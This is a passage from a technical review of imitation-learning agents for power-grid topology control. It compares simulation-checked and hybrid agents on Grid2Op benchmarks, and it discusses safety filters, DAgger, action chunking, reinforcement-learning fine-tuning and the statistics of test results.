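2. If it is between 0.97 and 1, act as the verify agent would.
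3. If it is above 1, ignore the model and let the expert simulate all available actions and choose one.

The greedy hybrid calls the greedy expert, and the N-1 hybrid calls the N-1 expert unless a line is out of service, in which case it also calls the greedy expert.

Suppose line C in the substation example has a loading of 1.07 and the model wrongly predicts moving D and the town. The simulation gives a loading of 1.73, so the verify agent does nothing and C stays overloaded. In a hybrid agent, the expert is already in control because C's loading is above 1. The expert simulates every action and can find that moving B and D lowers the highest loading to 0.87.

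The verify agent's rule is lenient. It passes a switch that only lowers C from 1.07 to 1.03, which is useful if nothing better is available. It also passes an action that raises the highest loading from 0.97 to 0.99.

The results for the fully connected network, with the average computing time per decision, are:

| Agent | Days completed, no outages | Days completed, random outages | Time per decision |
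|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 96.27% | 86.33% | 0.6 ms |
| Verify | 98.95% | 89.62% | 11 ms |
| Greedy hybrid | 99.85% | 93.76% | 33 ms |
| N-1 hybrid | 99.97% | 95.17% | 93 ms |
| Greedy expert | 99.73% | 81.79% | 677 ms |
| N-1 expert | 100.00% | 92.39% | 4,700 ms |

Without outages, the N-1 hybrid lost about two of the roughly 5,600 test days, compared with about 60 for the verify agent and 200 for the naive agent. The experts' figures without outages cover all 28,000 days, so very small differences between the experts and the other agents mean little.

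### Why checking helps less when lines fail

Without outages, checking each predicted action cuts the naive agent's share of lost days from 3.73% to 1.05%, a reduction of about 72%. With random outages, the share falls from 13.67% to 10.38%, a reduction of only 24%. For the two graph networks, the reductions are 74% and 80% without outages, and 22% and 26% with them.

In absolute terms, though, checking saves about three days in every hundred in both settings. The percentages differ because outages add about ten lost days per hundred, and checking prevents few of these.

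Sudden line failures may be one reason, because an action can pass the simulation at 10:00 and leave the grid unable to withstand the loss of a line at 11:00. But tests with one line out for the whole day, where nothing fails suddenly, suggest that this is not the main reason. Checking removed 54% of the lost days with line 2 out, but only 18% with line 6 out, when the grid is harder to run.

A better explanation is that a grid with little spare capacity often needs a good action, which the check cannot supply because it only blocks bad ones. The hybrid agents' results support this. A hybrid agent does exactly what the verify agent does until the first overload of the day. From then on, the expert looks for a remedy whenever a line is overloaded. With line 6 out, this reduced the share of lost days from 9.64% to 3.00%, so on most of the days that the verify agent lost, the grid could still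 have been saved after the first overload. The share fell by 86% on the intact grid and by 40% with random outages.

Some of the days with random outages may be impossible to complete, but no more than about 4.83% of them, the share that the N-1 hybrid lost. At least half of the days that the verify agent lost could therefore have been completed.

### Why the hybrids outperform their experts

With random outages, the greedy hybrid completed 12 percentage points more of the days than the greedy expert, and the N-1 hybrid completed nearly three points more than the N-1 expert. These gaps are much larger than the variation between runs. The result is odd because a hybrid agent uses the same expert for overloads, and otherwise relies on a model whose predicted actions differ from the experts' almost a quarter of the time.

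De Jong and colleagues offer two explanations. One is the models' bias towards common actions, described earlier. The other is that the training data left out the days on which an expert failed, so the models learned only from successes. A simple test of the second explanation would be to retrain a model with those days included.

A third possible explanation is that the greedy hybrid's model had learned from the N-1 expert how to prepare for line losses, but another result in the 2025 study shows that this can't be the only reason. The researchers trained heterogeneous graph networks only on the greedy expert's decisions with line 1 or line 3 out, and tested them while an opponent disabled those two lines at random. The greedy hybrid with these networks completed 97.82% of days, compared with 86.30% for the greedy expert. A model trained only on grids with a missing line may choose arrangements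 that suit such a grid even when all lines are in service, which would happen to prepare the grid for an outage.

The same test shows that simulation doesn't make up for missing training data. A greedy hybrid whose graph network was trained on the main dataset, which lacks these two outages, completed 94.74% of days. It failed to complete more than twice as many days as the hybrid whose network was trained on these outages, although both had the same expert to fall back on.

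### Working down a ranked list

The verify agent gives up after one rejected prediction. The agents in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* go on to the model's next choice. On the 118-bus grid, they work as follows:

1. If the highest line loading is below 90%, return substations to the default topology if the simulated loading stays below 80%. Otherwise, do nothing.
2. If the loading is above 90%, sort the 2,030 available actions by the model's output.
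3. Simulate them in that order and carry out the first one that brings every line below 90%.
4. If none does, do nothing.

The last rule can block a useful action. If the highest loading is 110% and the best available action would reduce it to 93%, the agent leaves the line overloaded.

A variant of the best agent also checks for line outages. It takes the model's top ten actions, simulates each with all lines in service and with each single line out, and picks the action with the lowest worst-case loading. If every action would leave an overload after some line outage, it picks the one with the lowest loading on the intact grid. The researchers excluded line 93 from this comparison because losing it starts a cascade whatever the agent does.

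The variant with the line-loss step scored 44.43 on average, compared with 43.84 for the same agent without it. The standard deviations between random seeds were 3.27 and 3.60. With 20 seeds for each agent, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.1 points, so a gain of 0.59 is weak evidence that the step helps. The median score fell slightly, from 43.96 to 43.49. The paper reports significance tests of the variant against four other agents, but not against the agent without the line-loss step. Since both agents ran on the same seeds, comparing them seed by seed would be more informative.

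Checking how each action would leave the grid after the loss of another line may still be worthwhile. But the model's top ten may contain no action that prepares the grid well for such a loss, because its soft labels came from simulations with no additional line out. A model trained on the worst-case loadings might produce a better shortlist.

### Computing time on small and large grids

On the 14-bus grid, the N-1 hybrid is about 50 times faster than the N-1 expert. When there are no outages, it loses hardly any more days than the expert. This speed is useful only on larger grids, as with the naive agent.

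The hybrid's average of 93 milliseconds also does not show how long its slowest decisions take. The verify agent takes 11 milliseconds and the N-1 expert takes 4,700. If the expert takes its usual time when the hybrid uses it, the average implies that it handles slightly under 2% of decisions. For the greedy hybrid, the share is about 3%. The hybrid is as slow as the expert on the decisions it passes to the expert, which are those where a line is already overloaded.

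On the 118-bus grid, simulating 2,030 actions one after another would take roughly 22 seconds, assuming each simulation takes about 11 milliseconds, as it does on the 14-bus grid. Repeating this for the loss of each of 185 lines would take about 69 minutes, and the overloaded line would have disconnected long before then. Checking only the model's top ten actions against the same line losses would take about 20 seconds. Simulations on the larger grid would be slower, and running them in parallel would save time, but checking 2,030 actions would still take about 200 times as long as checking ten.

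For large grids, this favours ranked lists over the hybrid agents of de Jong and colleagues. A ranked list limits the number of simulations in an emergency if the agent stops after a fixed number of actions. The version that continues until an action brings the loading below 90% may have to simulate all 2,030 actions.

### What a one-step simulation can miss

The simulation covers only the next five minutes. If an action leaves the highest loading at 0.96 and demand rises for the next hour, the overload occurs well after the check. By then, the agent may also have lost its best option, because the substation it switched is in its cooldown period or the new arrangement has made other remedies less effective.

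The check also assumes that no line fails. In the earlier example with 700 amperes on C and 500 on D, both lines are within their limits, so an action that leads to this state passes. If C then fails, D has to carry up to 160% of its limit.

The experiments have included little simulator error, because Grid2Op both runs the check and stands in for the real grid. The predicted and actual outcomes therefore differ mainly because of errors in the forecasts of production and demand. A control room's model may also contain a wrong line limit or an out-of-date breaker position. In 2006, E.ON's dispatchers lacked the correct protection setting for the line they were trying to relieve, and a simulation with the wrong setting could have made a dangerous action look safe.

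An agent can allow for such errors by using a stricter limit. Suppose that the errors in the simulated loadings are normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. An action with a simulated loading of 0.99 then has a 31% chance of overloading a line, and one with 0.95 has a chance of less than 1%. However, a stricter limit also makes the agent reject more actions that would have worked.

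A faulty check can also reject good actions. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* reports that agents had been sending actions to Grid2Op that included busbar settings for lines that were out. This made every action at the substations on both ends of those lines invalid. Removing these settings raised the average score of an existing reinforcement learning agent from 37.13 to 39.40, a larger gain than the one from checking line losses.

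### When doing nothing is the dangerous choice

Doing nothing is often unsafe in an overloaded grid, but the verify agent treats it as safe. If C is overloaded and the agent rejects moving D and the town, the model will probably predict the same move five minutes later. The agent rejects it again, and the simulator then disconnects C, so the check only delays the failure by about ten minutes.

The rule can also reject the better of two options, because it compares the loading after the predicted action with the present loading, not with the loading if the agent did nothing. Suppose the highest loading is 1.02 and demand is rising, so that doing nothing might lead to 1.08 and the predicted action to 1.05. Because 1.05 is above both 1 and the present 1.02, the agent rejects the action, and the loading rises to 1.08. Simulating the do-nothing option as well would fix this but require one more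 calculation.

An agent with a similar check can survive longer and still leave the grid overloaded. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, trained an agent on the 14-bus grid that could only disconnect single lines or do nothing. The check simulated each action one step ahead and replaced it with doing nothing if any line would exceed 98% of its limit. In 20 episodes with forced line outages, the agent lasted an average of 50 out of 200 steps without the check and 158 with it. Yet with the check, the highest line loading in an episode still averaged 114% of the limit. The check intervened about 24 times per episode, but blocking an action can't relieve a line that is already overloaded.

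In ordinary conditions, an agent taking random actions with the check lasted 102 steps, while the trained agent lasted 164 without it, so a check can't replace a competent policy. Malik acknowledges that simulating one step may miss delayed overloads. The study is weak evidence because it has few episodes and the preprint still contains drafting notes, but its results agree with those of the verify agent.

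### The Simplex architecture

Engineers in other safety-critical fields want to know that the next step is acceptable and that a safe way to continue will still exist after it. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) gives a practical reason why grid operators might want this too. Operators may be unable to verify every manufacturer's controller, and manufacturers may refuse to disclose how their controllers work. A safeguard around the controller can guarantee safety without knowledge of how the controller works, although it still needs a model of the equipment.

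The Simplex architecture has three parts: an advanced controller that performs well but has not been proven safe, a simpler baseline controller that has been proven safe, and a decision module that switches between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) cites a 1998 paper on using the architecture to upgrade control systems while they are running.

The design depends on recoverable states, from which the baseline controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. The decision module switches to the baseline controller if the proposed action could make the system unsafe before the next decision, or leave it in an unrecoverable state at that point. A system that starts in a recoverable state then stays safe whatever the advanced controller proposes, because every action the module accepts leads to another recoverable state, and the baseline controller can take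 over from the current state if the module rejects an action.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, using a simulated local grid with solar panels, a battery and a diesel generator. The advanced controller was a neural network that regulated the voltage of the solar panels' inverter, and the baseline was a conventional controller. The voltage had to stay within 3% of its target. In ordinary runs with only the solar panels connected, the network brought the voltage to its target in 68 milliseconds on average, compared with 102 milliseconds for the baseline, and the module never had to switch to the baseline.

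The researchers then replaced the network with a controller that kept pushing the voltage up. Over 100 runs, the module switched after 127.4 steps on average. Without the switch, the voltage would have crossed the limit after an average of 130.2 steps. Each step lasted 3.2 milliseconds, so the system could use the advanced controller until about 9 milliseconds before the voltage would have crossed the limit.

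The proof requires a model of the system, and Damare and colleagues compared theirs with the more detailed simulator they used for testing. With only the solar panels connected, the voltages differed by at most 0.08%. The module had switched at an average of 0.46% below the limit, so the margin was larger than the model error. They did not compare the model with physical equipment.

The hybrid grid agents resemble a Simplex design but don't meet its conditions. They hand control to an expert only once a line is overloaded, which may be too late to recover. Also, nobody has proved which states the experts can keep the grid running from. The N-1 expert completed nearly 28,000 days on the intact grid, which is strong evidence that it can handle similar days but doesn't cover the states a clone's mistakes can create. On the 118-bus grid, the guarantee would have to exclude the loss of line 93,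 since no agent in the tests could recover from it.

### Predictive safety filters

At each step, a predictive safety filter uses a model of the system to search several steps ahead for a sequence of actions that begins with the proposed one, respects all limits and ends in a state known to be safe. If such a sequence exists, the filter allows the proposed action. Otherwise, it substitutes the most similar action for which it can find such a sequence. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (2026) cites papers on these filters by Wabersich and Zeilinger from 2018 and 2021.

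If the filter finds a safe sequence of actions at the start, it is guaranteed to find one at every later step, because the remainder of the previous sequence is still available. This guarantee requires a model that is exact or whose errors stay within known bounds, a set of final states in which the system can remain safely, and a calculation that finishes in time.

*Safe Receding Horizon Mixed-Integer Differentiable Predictive Control for Degradation-Aware Battery Dispatch* (2026) applies a closely related method to battery storage. A neural network schedules charging and discharging, and a small optimisation problem corrects its output. The paper proves that the battery's charge stays within its limits whatever the network's weights are. In a seven-day test, the controller met all constraints and took 0.11 seconds per step, compared with 2.7 for a full optimisation, but its cost was 6.9%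 higher.

A battery is easy to keep within its limits because its charge depends only on what flows in and out, and both can be stopped. An overloaded grid has no comparable safe state to fall back on. Topology actions also make the search slow. The 112 choices on the 14-bus grid give 12,544 sequences of two actions and 1.4 million of three, and checking all the three-action sequences at 11 milliseconds each would take over four hours. However, a filter needs to find only one safe sequence. It could simulate the proposed action and then let the clone or the expert make the following decisions, if forecasts for that period were available.

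Looking ahead without a known safe final state cannot guarantee safety. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) describes a filter for a simulated vehicle that simulates possible steering commands over a short period and picks the acceptable one closest to the learned controller's choice. In 30 ordinary runs, the typical deviation from the path was almost the same, at 0.386 metres with the filter and 0.387 without it. When the vehicle started up to 4.2 metres off the path, the filter intervened often but did not prevent every departure from the permitted corridor. The paper calls it a practical filter and not a formal safety certificate, and the same is true of the verify agent.

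### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function suits systems that change continuously, such as voltage or frequency. It is a function h of the system's state that is positive within the limits, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The filter allows a control input only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The closer the system is to its limit, the more slowly it may approach it. Among the inputs that meet this condition, the filter picks the one closest to what the controller requested.

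Suppose a voltage must stay below 105% of its nominal value, h is the remaining distance to this limit, and α is 0.5 per second. At 104%, h is 1 percentage point, so the voltage may rise by at most αh = 0.5 points per second. At 104.9%, it may rise by at most 0.05 points per second. If the controller requests a rise of 0.8 points per second at 104%, the filter reduces it to 0.5. With this filter, a system that starts within its limits stays within them, provided that the model is accurate and the controls are always strong enough to meet the condition.

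Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026), in *Power System CBFs*, tested such filters on simulated grids with conventional controllers. On a 39-bus grid with ten generators, they raised all loads by 15% within one second. The filter reduced the worst voltage violation, measured by their barrier function, by a factor of 5.6. It couldn't eliminate the violation because it was only allowed small adjustments to the generators' voltage settings. If the voltage was too low, as a rise in load suggests, the lowest voltage rose from about 84% of nominal to 92%, against a lower limit of 95%. When they raised the loads by 20% over two seconds, the grid collapsed after 2.61 seconds without the filter. With it, the grid lasted the whole 3.8 seconds of the test, although the voltage still left the permitted range.

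The formal guarantee didn't apply in either case, because the controls were too weak to meet the condition. Albustami and colleagues could certify safety only for much milder events, such as a 2% rise in load with a small forecast error. Certifying the generator frequencies on the 39-bus grid over a 2.5-second period took about eight minutes of computing. During operation, the filter's computing time averaged less than the 20 milliseconds available per step but peaked at 87 milliseconds.

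This method suits clones that control generators or voltages better than those that switch busbars. Its theory covers the smooth behaviour between switching events, but a topology action changes the line flows abruptly. The method is also hard to apply to large grids, as the one-time preparation took minutes for the 39-bus grid but did not finish in a practical time for a 140-bus grid.

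## Training methods that reduce accumulated error

Checking actions does not change the model, so it keeps proposing the same mistakes. Training can reduce these mistakes by adding examples of situations that the expert would rarely reach on its own.

### Asking the expert about the clone's own situations

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, finds such situations by letting the clone make mistakes. Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2011. On a simulated grid it would work as follows:

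1. Record the expert and train a first clone on its decisions.
2. Let the clone run the grid, and store every situation in which it had to decide.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of these situations, without carrying out the answers.
4. Add the answers to all earlier examples and train a new clone on the whole collection.
5. Repeat from step 2 several times, then keep the clone that does best on validation runs.

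Suppose line C is at 107% of its limit and the clone picks a switching action that only brings it down to 103%. The expert would have cleared the overload at once, so its recordings contain nothing like the state the clone faces five minutes later. After a round of DAgger, the training data include that state and the expert's action for it. One round is rarely enough, because the retrained clone will reach other states that the data don't cover.

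Ross and colleagues also let the expert make some of the decisions in step 2, with a share that shrinks each round, because an early clone can make so many mistakes that it mostly reaches situations a better clone would never reach. In their experience, though, giving the clone full control after the first round often works best.

The guarantee builds on the bound uTε, where u is the most that one wrong action can cost if the expert takes over afterwards, and ε is the error rate in the situations the clone reaches. DAgger trains on those situations. After enough rounds, at least one of the clones has an extra cost of at most

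uTε_N + a constant,

where ε_N is the lowest average loss that any single policy of the chosen type could achieve on everything collected in N rounds. The constant does not depend on T, so for a fixed u the loss no longer grows with the square of the run's length.

The number of training rounds needed grows roughly with uT, even with unlimited runs in each round. For a day of 288 steps (T = 288), uT is 864 if a mistake loses three steps (u = 3) and about 83,000 if it loses the whole day (u = 288). The theorem leaves out constant factors, so these figures are not forecasts, but 83,000 is far more rounds than anyone trains for. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally don't have.

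If the clone pushes C to 173% of its limit and the simulator disconnects it at once, the expert has no chance to demonstrate a recovery. DAgger can still help by having the expert label the state just before the mistake, but only if the model can learn the correct action there.

Errors that distribution shift doesn't cause may be harder to remove. The fully connected network that de Jong and colleagues trained disagreed with the experts on about a fifth of its training examples. Those examples all came from the experts' runs, so these errors are not due to distribution shift. If they come from missing forecasts, more labels won't remove them, and ε_N will stay high however many rounds the training lasts.

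De Jong and colleagues proposed DAgger as future work in 2024. No published trial on topology control seems to have followed, although a small one could easily have gone unnoticed. The closest evidence comes from dispatch, where Xu, Zhu and colleagues used a second training stage that followed DAgger's central idea. That stage used more than a million labels, so part of its gain may come from the amount of data rather than its source.

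### What the labels cost

The N-1 expert takes an average of 4.7 seconds per decision on the 14-bus grid, so relabelling 100,000 situations would take about 131 hours on one processor. The figures below for the 118-bus grid use the earlier rough estimates of simulation time.

| Expert | Time per label | 100,000 labels on one processor |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 14-bus grid | 0.68 seconds | 19 hours |
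| N-1, 14-bus grid | 4.7 seconds | 131 hours |
| Greedy, 118-bus grid | about 22 seconds | 25 days |
| N-1, 118-bus grid | about 69 minutes | 13 years |

The labels are independent, so 100 processors would cut the 131 hours to about 1.3, but the 13 years would still take about seven weeks. The clone also has to reach each situation before it can be labelled. At 1.85 decisions a day, 100,000 decisions would require about 54,000 simulated days. That is nearly twice as many as de Jong and colleagues had, so the clones would have to run many days more than once.

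The same simulations could also supply soft labels at almost no extra cost.

Human operators can't supply labels on this scale. At one minute per situation, 100,000 labels would take one person 1,667 hours, roughly a working year. At ten minutes, which allows some time for a power-flow study, they would take about ten working years. DAgger also collects labels in rounds, so the operators have to finish each batch before the next clone can be trained.

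The answers may also be less reliable. Van der Sar and colleagues note that simulation is computationally demanding with current models, so operators often rely on experience to solve problems in real time. That experience is of limited use when the clone has produced a busbar arrangement that no operator would have created. An operator on shift also knows how the grid reached its present state and what maintenance comes next, while someone labelling a stored snapshot sees only the state the clone has left partway through its work. The operator never finds out whether the suggested remedy would have worked, because the clone's action was the one carried out. There seems to be little research on how much these difficulties affect operators' answers.

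### Asking only when models disagree

One way to reduce the number of labels needed is to ask the expert only about situations in which the model is unsure. Haridas, Hamadeh and Dash (2023), in *DADAgger*, measured uncertainty by how much several versions of a model disagreed. To avoid the computation needed to train many networks, they ran one network 10 or 25 times on each situation, switching off a different random part of it each time. The expert then labelled only the situations where the outputs varied most.

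The test of the method used a driving game in which a network steers a car around a track from images, with five training runs of ten rounds each per setting. When the expert labelled 40% of the situations, every run produced a clone that could finish a lap, even if the situations were chosen at random. At 20%, all five runs succeeded when the situations were chosen by disagreement, but only two of five did when they were chosen at random. If the two methods were equally good, chance would still produce a gap this large in favour of disagreement about one time in twelve. At 10%, the paper's text and its results table give conflicting results for random selection.

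The savings probably arise because most of a lap is straight road and neighbouring images are almost identical. Ordinary DAgger collected mainly examples of driving straight ahead, while selection by disagreement picked a higher proportion of turns. In another experiment, the researchers started with no recordings and used the method to build the whole dataset. The resulting 746 examples, fewer than the 1,139 in their usual starting set, were enough to train a network that could drive the track.

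On the 14-bus grid, labelling a fifth of the situations would reduce the N-1 expert's time from 131 hours to 26. De Jong and colleagues already had five copies of each network, and running all five takes only about 3 milliseconds. However, the copies would often disagree when two actions leave almost the same loading, so the expert would spend hours labelling situations where the choice barely matters.

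It is worse if the models agree on a wrong answer. Haridas and colleagues occasionally saw this happen. The expert never labelled the situation, so the car repeated the mistake. This may be why 30 of the 50 rounds failed in similar ways in the experiment that started without recordings. Five grid models trained on data without sudden outages could easily share a mistake about such outages. To guard against this, an experimenter could also ask the expert what to do whenever a simulation rejects the predicted action, and ask about the last few decisions before every lost day.

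### A trial on battery charging

*Deep-MPC* (Espin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied DAgger to another power system with strict limits, the charging of a single lithium-ion battery cell. The expert was a model predictive controller, a program that simulates the battery over the next four ten-second steps and calculates the best charging current. The controller had to keep the current within 10 amperes, the voltage at or below 4.2 volts, and the temperature at or below 40 °C. It had access to the simulated battery's internal state and exact properties. The clone received only the target charge and the last 20 measurements of voltage, temperature and current, with random noise added to the voltage and temperature.

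The researchers first recorded 500 runs of 200 steps each, with the expert in control. They then added 100 runs in each of 15 rounds, halving the expert's share of the decisions each round. The battery's capacity, resistance and starting conditions varied between runs.

In the main test, the clone had to charge a battery from 25% to 90% within 4,000 seconds. It followed the expert's charging curve closely, although its current fluctuated. Across 100 simulations with different batteries, its current differed from the expert's by −0.03 amperes on average, with a standard deviation of 2.66 amperes. The average is small because errors in both directions cancelled out. A typical error of 2.66 amperes is large when the test needs an average current of about 4 amperes, although the researchers call the match exceptional.

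Espin and colleagues say the clone met the limits "in most instances" but give no count, and they acknowledge that it can't guarantee meeting them. They also claim an improvement over plain cloning but don't report measuring it. They could have tested the network trained on the first 500 runs alone. A fairer comparison would have used a clone trained on 2,000 expert runs, so that both controllers had the same amount of data. The study therefore shows that DAgger can produce a usable charging controller, but not that it works better than cloning.

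### Recording recoveries in advance

Experimenters can also disturb the expert's actions while recording demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues analysed a simple version for continuous controls. The expert chooses an action, and the experimenters add a small random error before carrying it out but record the original action. At the next step, the expert responds to the resulting deviation, so the recordings show how to correct it.

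Some of the runs have to stay undisturbed, because the random errors gradually shift a run away from the expert's normal path, and a clone trained only on shifted runs may never learn that path exactly. With a mixture of disturbed and undisturbed runs, the clone's errors provably cannot grow exponentially under conditions that include smooth dynamics and an expert that recovers from small deviations. The experimenters collect the data once and never have to ask the expert about the clone's mistakes. In tests with a simulated running robot, large enough disturbances helped about as much as methods that return to the expert repeatedly. On a more complex humanoid robot, the methods that return to the expert sometimes did worse than the disturbances, partly because early clones performed so badly that their runs were of little use.

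A busbar choice can't be slightly wrong in this way, so the closest equivalent is to occasionally replace the expert's action with another permissible one and record what the expert does five minutes later. The replacement has to leave a problem that the expert can still repair. For example, it could be a switch that brings C down to only 103%, but not one that makes the simulator disconnect C at once.

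Forced outages are another option. *Managing power grids through topology actions* (Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Huawei team built its list of 208 useful actions for the 2020 competition. The team found 146 of them with a greedy search on the grid as it was, and the other 62 with a second search during which it forcibly disconnected important lines. The agent that generated the training examples tried those 62 first and looked at the rest only if none was good enough. Nobody seems to have tested the agent without the 62 actions, so their contribution is unknown.

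Recording an expert during sudden outages would fill the most obvious gap in the training data for the 14-bus clones, but the expert must handle outages well and run fast enough. The N-1 hybrid may be suitable, since it handled random outages better than the N-1 expert and is much faster. But when no line is overloaded, its decisions come from the clone, and copying these would train the new model on the old one's mistakes. An experimenter could keep the decisions made during overloads and have the N-1 expert relabel the others.

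### Committing to several actions at once

In action chunking, the model predicts a sequence of actions instead of one, and the agent carries out several of them before looking at the system again. Ignoring new information during that time can stop a clone from reacting badly to its own errors. Designers of robot controllers use the method widely.

In the earlier generator example, for instance, the output is d megawatts off schedule, and 80% of any deviation remains after five minutes without intervention. The expert halves the deviation every five minutes, so the corrections are 0.3d, then 0.15d, then 0.075d. The clone has learned to make corrections of the right size in the wrong direction.

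| Time | Clone decides every 5 minutes | Clone commits to three actions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100% | 100% |
| 5 minutes | 110% | 110% |
| 10 minutes | 121% | 103% |
| 15 minutes | 133% | 90% |

When the clone chooses a new action every five minutes, it responds to a larger deviation each time and pushes harder in the wrong direction. When it commits to three actions at a time, the planned pushes get smaller, and the generator's tendency to settle outweighs them. Over four hours, a deviation of 0.1 megawatts grows to almost 10 megawatts with single actions and shrinks to about 0.02 megawatts with groups of three. Committing to two actions would not be enough, because at the clone's next observation the deviation would still be 103% of its size at the previous one.

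Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the system settles by itself, and the clone carries out a long enough sequence of predicted actions without using new observations partway through, its error over a whole run is at most a constant multiple of its error on the expert's recordings, however long the run. The required sequence is usually short. Predicting several actions but using only the first gives no such protection.

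*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* disputes the common explanation that the benefit comes from a shorter horizon, which leaves fewer decisions at which errors can accumulate. It tests clones that make a new decision at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. These delayed clones make as many decisions as ordinary ones, so their horizon is no shorter. The table gives success rates on simulated robot tasks, using the best sequence length or delay for each set.

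| Success rate (%) | 90 household tasks | Hanging up a tool |
|---|---|---|
| One action from the current observation | 68.9 | 28.0 |
| Sequence of actions | 89.2 | 75.2 |
| One action from an older observation | 94.0 | 51.6 |
| One action, observation age varied at random | 93.6 | 71.8 |

On the household tasks, delayed clones did better than clones that used action chunking. According to the paper, old observations can help because they contain less of the clone's accumulated error and because people often act with a delay, for example by pausing before they pull a drawer open. The paper's upper bound on accumulated error is the same for both methods. Over 20 steps, the growth factor in this bound is about a million for single actions and about 1,300 for either sequences of five actions or a delay of five steps.

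A fixed delay wasn't enough for the tool task, where the paper attributes the remaining benefit to averaging. A model that predicts sequences learns to predict each action from observations of many ages, so it behaves like a group of models whose errors partly cancel out. Varying the observation's age at random recovered most of the benefit. These findings don't contradict the proof by Zhang and colleagues, which covers experts that act without delay, but they weaken the case that making fewer decisions explains the results in practice.

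A line can fail partway through a sequence of actions. Suppose an agent commits to three switching actions at 08:00, 08:05 and 08:10, and a line fails at 08:02. If this overloads another line, the agent uses both of its chances to relieve the overload, at 08:05 and 08:10, on actions chosen for an intact grid. A delayed clone has the same weakness because it would detect the outage late.

The random-outage tests disable a line twice in 288 steps. A three-action sequence has two intervals in which an outage could go unnoticed, so the chance per sequence is about 2 × 2/288, or 1.4%. At 1.85 sequences a day, an outage would fall within a sequence on nearly 3% of days. Not all of those days would end in failure, but the added risk could be substantial, since the naive agent failed on only 3.73% of days without outages. Lines in real grids fail much less often, though the consequences are worse.

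The agent could drop the rest of a sequence whenever a line trips or the loadings differ from those predicted. This would remove most of the danger and keep the benefit in undisturbed periods, but that benefit is probably small for topology control. Line flows respond to the current topology at once, so deviations don't grow slowly as they do in the generator example. Rule-based experts also act without human delays, and only 7.5% of the greedy expert's actions led directly to another action. Sequences make more sense for redispatch, where generators take time to change their output. For busbar switching, averaging several models that all take the current grid state as input would be a safer way to get the remaining benefit.

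### Reinforcement learning after cloning

When reinforcement learning follows cloning, the agent learns from a reward instead of the expert's answers. The reward can account for how much harm an action does, which cloning ignores. A switching action that blacks out the grid ends the reward for the rest of the run, while a harmless disagreement with the expert reduces it little or not at all. The agent also trains in the situations that its own actions create.

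Fine-tuning a cloned agent with reinforcement learning can also erase good habits, because once the expert's labels are gone, only the reward preserves what the clone learned. For example, a grid arrangement that prepares for a line failure earns no extra reward in a run without failures, so an agent that trains mostly on such runs may stop choosing it. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, limits how much the policy changes in one update, but many small updates can still erase a behaviour.

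The 2023 study by Lehna and colleagues compares such an agent with the rule-based expert behind it. The clone matched the expert's choice only 37% of the time, although the expert's action was among its top 20 in 92% of cases. After reinforcement learning, the finished agent worked down its ranked list and simulated each action. Over 24 scenarios and 30 random seeds, the scores were:

| Agent | Mean score |
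|---|---|
| Original greedy expert | 38.44 |
| Expert that also simulates line losses | 41.88 |
| The same, with a return to the default topology in calm periods | 48.90 |
| Clone of this last expert after reinforcement learning | 49.12 |

The scores of the last two agents are statistically indistinguishable. Given the variation between seeds, reinforcement learning could have raised or lowered the score by about two points. By comparison, adding two rules to the expert raised its score by more than ten points. Reinforcement learning did change the agent's behaviour. The trained agent was faster, and in one run that the researchers examined closely, it diverted power through different substations than the expert did.

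The study gives no score for the clone before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how much the agent gained from training and how much from the simulations. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* comes closer to this comparison. It includes a reference agent from *HUGO* (2024) that went through the same stages of cloning and reinforcement learning. With the correction for disconnected lines, that agent scored 39.40, compared with 37.54 for a plain clone with hard labels and 43.84 for the best clone with soft labels. All three simulated their ranked actions. The two clones became active at 90% line loading and the *HUGO* agent at 95%, and their networks differed too, so the scores don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. They do show that better labels can help more than an extra training stage. The paper leaves reinforcement learning that starts from a soft-label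 clone to future work.

Reinforcement learning can also make an agent dependent on the simulator it trained in. In the 2020 competition, the Huawei team's final agent scored 52.42, compared with 44.69 for its rule-based expert. When Lehna and colleagues ran the same agent on a later version of Grid2Op, it performed poorly on all 30 seeds, although the rule-based expert still worked. They left the agent out of their comparison and don't explain the drop.

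## Deciding whether the agent may act alone, advise or stay out

The Huawei agent performed poorly on a later version of Grid2Op, which suggests that a good test score is weak evidence of how an agent will perform under other conditions. A grid company needs to know what its tests can establish before it gives an imitation agent a role.

The test has to be closed-loop, so that the agent's own actions determine the situations it meets next. It should also include outages missing from the training data. De Jong and colleagues ran such a test with random outages of lines 1 and 3. These outages were milder than the familiar ones, since an agent that did nothing completed 54.2% of days with them, compared with 46.6%. Yet the naive agent with the fully connected network completed only 83.7% of days, down from 86.3% with the familiar outages, a drop that a test with only familiar outages would have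 missed.

The third requirement is a log of every action that the simulation check vetoed. Each entry should contain the situation, the proposed action, the loading simulated for it, what the agent did instead and how the loading changed afterwards. On the intact grid, checking cut the days lost with the fully connected network from about 200 to about 60, but a count of completed days doesn't show how many dangerous proposals the check stopped. Vetoes also reveal changes sooner than failures do, because they are more frequent. It would take decades to notice that an agent's failure rate had doubled from once in ten years to once in five, but if an agent that normally has nine vetoes in a quarter has eighteen, something has probably changed in the grid or in the data.

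### What 5,600 days without a failure can show

De Jong and colleagues' best agents, the N-1 hybrids with graph networks, completed 100.00% of roughly 5,600 test days without outages. The standard deviation across the five copies of each network was 0.00, so every copy apparently completed every day.

Suppose that such an agent fails on any given day with probability p, and that days are independent. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − p)⁵⁶⁰⁰. The largest p that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time solves

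(1 − p)⁵⁶⁰⁰ = 0.05,

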